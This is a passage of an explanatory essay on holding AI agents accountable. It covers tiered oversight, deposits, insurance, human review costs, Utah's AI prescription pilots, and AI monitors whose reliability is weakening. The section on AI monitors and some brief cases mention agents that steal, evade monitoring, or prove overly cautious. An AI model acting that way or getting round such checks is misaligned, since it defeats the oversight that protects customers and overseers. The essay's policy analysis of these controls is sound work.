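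Complete logs would also expose customers' private details and firms' bargaining positions. Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. An insurer's agent could prove that it had enough money to pay a contractor without disclosing its budget. The method works for precise statements such as "the balance is at least 10,000", but it would not help an auditor decide whether refusing a claim was fair, because the auditor would need to read the file.

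### Oversight in tiers

People cannot watch agents that make thousands of decisions a second, so *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes three tiers of oversight. AI overseers would monitor every transaction, enforce simple rules and flag anything suspicious. Automated adjudicators would examine the flagged cases and could freeze an account or payment while they gathered evidence. Human experts would decide only new, complex or high-stakes cases.

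Suppose a market handles 10 million transactions a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The first tier flags 10,000 transactions, including 900 of the harmful ones. The second tier settles 99% of the flagged transactions and passes the remaining 100 to human experts. The experts can study those 100 carefully, but they will never see the 100 harmful transactions that the first tier missed. To estimate how many it misses, they would also have to review a random sample of unflagged transactions, as the engineers did when they repeated readings in Gujarat.

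The proposal's case for speed is convincing, because a temporary freeze can stop a fraud long before a person could read the first message and is easy to reverse if the alarm was false. Its case for independence is weaker, since an overseer built on the same model as the agents it watches may miss the same problems they do. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends that AI judges come from independent bodies that undergo strict tests, but does not say who would choose or pay those bodies. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the judges' honesty could depend on who does.

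### Rules for the market itself

*Distributional AGI Safety* is mainly about the more distant danger that groups of limited agents could together acquire general abilities that none has alone, but many of its proposals would also help with ordinary accountability. One is to use circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, that respond to signs of trouble such as a sudden jump in transactions. The mildest would raise fees or slow down particular agents, and the strongest would pause all but essential activity.

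Agents would also have to deposit money before taking on risky work, and would lose it if an independent overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently. If cheating brings a gain of *g* and the overseer catches it with probability *p*, the deposit deters cheating when

deposit > *g*/*p*

If a firm can gain 1,000 by cheating, the deposit must exceed 2,000 to deter it when the overseer catches half of all cheating, and 20,000 when the overseer catches only 5%. Where work is hard to check, small firms may be unable to afford the deposit, so requiring one would favour large firms. Better checking is therefore needed to keep small firms in the market.

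Tomašev and colleagues recognise that competition could also undermine safety. Careful checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so a careless rival can undercut it if customers can't tell them apart. They hope customers will pay more for agents with safety certificates. This would work only if the certificates were reliable, and their reliability again depends on who pays the certifier.

The largest obstacle is getting agents to trade inside such a market. The proposal would separate it from the open internet and from real financial systems, with controlled points of contact. But agents already buy and sell outside any such market, and the market is useful only if it affects the outside world. Neither paper tests its design. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends starting with small trials, such as managing a university campus's electricity or a city's delivery vehicles, which would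 at least show whether the logs and freezes work when something goes wrong.

### Licensed regulators and compulsory insurance

Governments may lack the staff and expertise to supervise thousands of small firms that use fast-changing agents. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments license private regulators instead. The government would set targets, such as a maximum rate of wrongly refused claims. Each company would have to hire a licensed regulator, which would write detailed rules and inspect the company, using whatever technology worked best. Regulators would compete for clients, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that missed the targets.

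Competition should encourage cheaper and better methods of inspection. It could also reproduce Gujarat's original system, in which auditors won business by being lenient with their clients. Random assignment would remove the incentive to be lenient, but it would remove the competition for clients that is supposed to drive improvement. A government could keep the competition if it regularly checked a random sample of each regulator's clients itself and published the results. It would need enough expertise to repeat the checks, but far fewer staff than inspecting every firm would require.

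Compulsory insurance addresses the problem that small firms cannot pay for large harms they cause. The firm in the earlier example has assets of 2 million and can spend 100,000 on a safeguard that removes a 1% chance of causing 50 million in harm. If the law required it to insure against the full 50 million, a fair premium would include 500,000 for this risk. The firm would then save money by installing the safeguard, provided the insurer could verify it and cut the premium. The insurer could also compensate anyone who was harmed.

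Insurance works less well when many firms fail together. Suppose 1,000 suppliers each have a 1% chance a year of causing 50 million in harm. Claims would average about 500 million a year, but if all the suppliers rent the same model and fail only when the model fails, the insurer could face 50 billion in claims at once. Insurers have reason to be wary of such losses. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

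If insurers refuse to cover AI agents, a law that makes insurance compulsory will shut small suppliers out of the market. The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power. Plant operators there must buy as much private insurance as the market offers, and if an accident at any plant costs more than that insurance covers, they all contribute to the excess, up to a limit. A comparable fund for AI agents could collect most from the few companies whose models other suppliers rent, since they are best able to prevent a failure that affects many agents at once and to pay for one.

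## Where people can still decide, check and stop

Liability and insurance determine who pays after an agent has caused harm. People can also intervene earlier. An insurer's staff have four kinds of control over agents that handle claims:

- They set the goal, including the limits an agent works under, such as a ceiling on payments.
- They approve an act beforehand, for example by releasing each payment.
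- They review decisions afterwards and correct the wrong ones.
- They stop a payment, an agent or the whole system.

Who has these powers depends partly on where the firm's boundary runs.

### One claim, three arrangements

Suppose a pipe bursts in a policyholder's kitchen. An AI agent estimates from her photographs that the repair will cost 6,000, and adds a note that it can't see behind the cabinets and someone should visit. Nobody acts on the note, and another agent schedules a 6,000 payment to a repair company as full settlement. The policyholder objects that the wall behind the cabinets is rotten and the job will cost 11,000. She wants the insurer to stop the payment before the cheaper repair begins.

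In the first arrangement, the insurer runs all the agents itself. The photographs, the estimate and the note are in one file, so a claims manager can find the note and put the payment on hold. A year later, an auditor can read the whole file and search other claims for ignored notes. But the auditor has only the insurer's copy and cannot rerun the estimate if the old model is no longer available.

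In the second case, the insurer has authorised a contractor to settle claims of up to 10,000. The contractor's agent hires another firm's agent to make the estimate, receives only the figure, and instructs a payment company. The policyholder complains to the insurer, which has to ask the contractor to stop the payment. If the agents settle claims within minutes, the request will come too late. The insurer still owes her whatever the policy covers. The insurer's file has no record of the note, so an auditor will find it only if the estimating firm kept it and the contracts give the auditor access.

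In the third case, the same outside firms do the work, but the insurer pays only after one of its employees approves the payment. The contract requires the contractor to deliver the photographs and the original estimate with its notes. The employee can read the note and refuse to pay. The auditor finds the evidence and the name of the person who approved the payment, but not how the estimating agent arrived at 6,000.

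| | Integrated insurer | Chain of hired agents | Insurer that keeps sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the evidence | The insurer | Each firm sees its own part | The insurer sees what the contract requires |
| Who can stop the payment | The insurer | The contractor or the payment company | The insurer, until it signs off |
| Who answers to the customer | The insurer | The insurer | The insurer |
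| What an auditor finds a year later | One full file, with no outside copy to compare | Records at several firms, some perhaps missing | The evidence and a named approver |

The insurer is always responsible to the customer, but in the chain it is responsible for a payment it can't stop. Keeping an employee's sign-off solves this only if the employee actually reviews the claim. The auditor might find that she approved it four seconds after opening it, or that a colleague's prompt now approves every claim below 10,000. Such a prompt adds to what *Redrawing the AI Map* calls rule debt.

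### Five minutes per decision

If an insurer's agents make 10,000 decisions a day and a reviewer needs five minutes to check each one, checking them all takes about 833 hours. With seven hours of reviewing in a working day, the insurer would need about 119 reviewers. One reviewer could check 84 decisions a day, less than 1% of the total. If she had to approve all 10,000 alone, she would have about two and a half seconds for each.

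Approving decisions beforehand is worth the cost when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that a decision is wrong, *d* is the share of wrong decisions the reviewer catches, *L* is the average loss from a wrong decision, and *c* is the cost of a check. A reviewer who costs 300 a day costs about 3.60 per check. Suppose 1% of decisions are wrong and she catches 60% of those. If a wrong decision loses 500 on average, a check saves 3 and isn't worth making. If it loses 5,000, a check saves 30. The insurer should therefore have people approve only the large claims. If these are one claim in twenty, it needs six reviewers.

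Checking a random sample afterwards takes much less work, but it finds some problems better than others. The table's figures are for one hypothetical reviewer who checks 84 decisions a day and recognises every error.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Wrong decisions per day | Chance of finding at least one that day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | Over 99% |
| 1% | 100 | 57% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.8% |

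The reviewer would notice a bad software update on the first day, though perhaps after 1,000 customers had received wrong decisions. She would take about four months on average to find an error that occurs once a day, so sampling is poor protection against a rare but disastrous mistake.

Stopping the agents also delays correct decisions. If they make 10,000 decisions a day and 10% are wrong, halting everything for a day prevents 1,000 wrong decisions and delays 9,000 correct ones. Halting only the affected claims would delay fewer correct decisions, but staff first have to know which claims are affected.

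People are sometimes too slow to intervene. Tomašev and colleagues compare markets of agents with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped to end the fall. People had made the important decision earlier, when they chose what would trigger the pause.

Limits people set in advance apply to every decision with almost no extra effort, but they prevent only the problems those people foresaw. A rule against full settlement before a recommended visit has taken place would have helped the policyholder who was offered 6,000, but a 10,000 ceiling on payments would not.

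### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best data on what users do. It covers use of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, and a sample of about a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Claude Code normally asks permission before it acts, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

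The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that, as people gain experience, they move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

The rise in interruptions is only modest evidence that users oversee the agent carefully. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more guidance. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

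Users also left the agent alone for longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the length of the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was steady across model releases, so Anthropic thinks growing trust may partly explain it.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. These pauses let people decide without watching every step, but only if the agent asks at the right moment and somebody answers. In the kitchen claim, the estimating agent did recommend a visit.

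People appeared to be involved in 73% of actions by the customers' agents. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, where mistakes may be harder to spot.

Only 0.8% of actions in the sample appeared irreversible. At that rate, 80 of an insurer's 10,000 daily decisions would be irreversible, few enough for one reviewer to approve beforehand. But almost half of the sampled actions were in software engineering, where people can often test the work and undo mistakes. An insurer can also reverse a wrongly refused claim, but only if the policyholder complains.

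Approval can also become a formality when people are asked for it often. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. That alone does not prove they were careless, because most of the requests may have been harmless. An insurer could measure its reviewers' attention by adding some decisions it knows are wrong to the ones they review, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

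The software developer Simon Willison argues that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make agents safe. He prefers Claude Code's auto mode, in which software screens the agent's actions, but notes that it would not have prevented the action in 11% of the cases tested.

Anthropic argues that regulators should ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively, rather than require them to approve every action. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from lighter rules, but the calculations about reviewers support its argument when decisions are low-stakes and reversible. The argument is weaker when a single action can do lasting harm. Anthropic also accepts that people may be slower to give up step-by-step approval in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

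### A timetable for loosening control

Claude Code's users loosen control when they feel ready. In Utah, regulators and a company, Nolla Health, agreed in advance on the conditions for an app that prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. Nolla Health announced the pilot in October 2026. *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Lund, 2026) describes three stages.

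| Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| Up to 500 | The app prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a sample, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports weekly reviews of the sample in the last stage, while Nolla describes the sample as 10% of prescriptions each month. The app can move to the next stage only if it agrees with physicians at least 95% of the time, it causes no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing.

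If none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction to a treatment, that rules out only fairly common harms. If the treatment caused serious reactions in 3% of patients, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in the first 100. With 500 patients, a reaction rate of 0.6% would give about the same chance of seeing none. Such a record is reasonable evidence that an acne cream is safe, but weak evidence that a potentially lethal drug is.

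Much of the pilot's safety comes from fixed limits. The app can choose only from treatments approved in advance, offers no oral medicines and does not treat severe acne. The pilot also ends after a year unless Utah extends it, so the state can stop it without having to prove that something went wrong.

Nolla remains responsible even as its physicians check less. Its contract with the state, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the app and forbids it to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. The company may also give patient data, without names, to outside auditors vetted by the state.

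An earlier Utah pilot loosened control in a similar way for riskier medicines. Doctronic's agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions. Physicians review its decisions in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Drug Topics (2026) reports that a Doctronic physician will still be listed as the prescriber once the AI decides alone, and that the company and its physicians accept liability. Patients would therefore know whom to hold responsible, but a physician's name on the prescription would no longer mean that a physician had considered it.

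In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. In early results from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, and the system was generally too cautious. This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that patients do well, because clinicians and the AI may make the same mistake. The state also removed one drug from the pilot and began an independent evaluation.

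In November 2026 Utah published a draft law that separates these kinds of control. Under the draft, a review would count as "meaningful" only if a licensed provider evaluated the output for the particular patient before the patient received it (Nonalgorithmic, *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*, 2026). By that definition, Nolla's reviews would stop being meaningful after the first stage. The distinction is useful because a later review may improve the app for future patients but cannot prevent harm to someone who has already used the medicine.

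A timetable like Utah's also needs a way to tighten control again. If a company replaces the underlying model after 500 patients, the earlier results may not apply to the new one. It would be sensible to return to an earlier stage until the new model has its own results.

### When the monitor is also an AI

Companies increasingly use other AI models to monitor agents because people cannot review everything agents do. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how such a monitor can trigger an automatic safeguard or call in a person. It calls a system monitorable to the extent that others can tell what the system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

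AI models are becoming harder to monitor. AISI tests leading models before their release, and its *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, and cites recent incidents, including one in AISI's own testing.

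The finding affects three of the four kinds of control, though it does not mean that monitors have stopped working. If a monitor misses a suspicious payment, nobody is asked to approve it, the later review may overlook it, and nobody knows there is something to stop. Hiring more reviewers would not help much if they saw only the cases the monitor selected.

Some limits do not depend on understanding the agent. A bank can refuse any transfer above 10,000, whatever reasons the agent gives. An insurer can deny its agents access to files they do not need, and hold each settlement for a day so that the policyholder has time to object. These measures limit the damage a bad decision can do, although they do not distinguish bad decisions from good ones. They should become more valuable if monitoring gets worse.

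### Companies between the buyer and the seller

Some companies that neither order the work nor do it can also limit or stop agents. In the chain that handled the kitchen claim, these might include a model provider, an orchestrator, a payment network and a cloud host, which rents out the computers.

| Company | What it can stop | What it usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Every agent that uses its model | Separate requests, often without the rest of the job |
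| Orchestrator | Work it would have sent to a supplier | The user's request and the suppliers' answers |
| Payment network | A payment, and sometimes its completion or refund | The amount and the parties, but not whether the claim was fair |
| Cloud host | The computers on which the agents run | How much computing its customer uses, but seldom what the agents decide |

Model providers can act quickly and on a large scale. If a contractor's agents were stealing from ten insurers, the model provider could cut off all the agents at once, while each insurer could protect only itself. A provider's rules and training also limit what every agent built on its model will do, so the provider helps set the goal for companies it has never dealt with.

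AI providers are badly placed to judge individual decisions. Anthropic says it cannot reliably link the separate requests of a customer's agent into one session, or see whether a person checks the result later. It might notice an agent that tries to steal passwords, but not that an insurer has ignored a note about a kitchen. Giving providers more data would help them spot such errors, but would also show them more of their customers' business.

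They are also only weakly accountable to the people their decisions affect. The policyholder has no contract with the model provider or the cloud host. If either of them cuts off the contractor by mistake, she may wait weeks for her money without being able to demand an explanation. An orchestrator's power over suppliers raises the same difficulty, because she lacks even the contract that a supplier may be able to rely on. Liability rules may not help her much if her only loss is financial.

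Intermediaries have used this kind of power before. In December 2010 Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which had begun publishing secret American diplomatic cables, and Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped processing donations to it. No court had ordered them to. In 2013 Iceland's supreme court ordered Visa's local partner to resume processing the donations, but by then the block had lasted more than two years.

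Regulators could require these companies to give reasons for a suspension, hear appeals quickly and stop no more than necessary. In an emergency, the companies would still have to act first and explain later. An insurer can protect its customers by arranging a second model provider and keeping a way to pay urgent claims by hand. Paying by hand will work only if the insurer still employs people who know how to assess claims.
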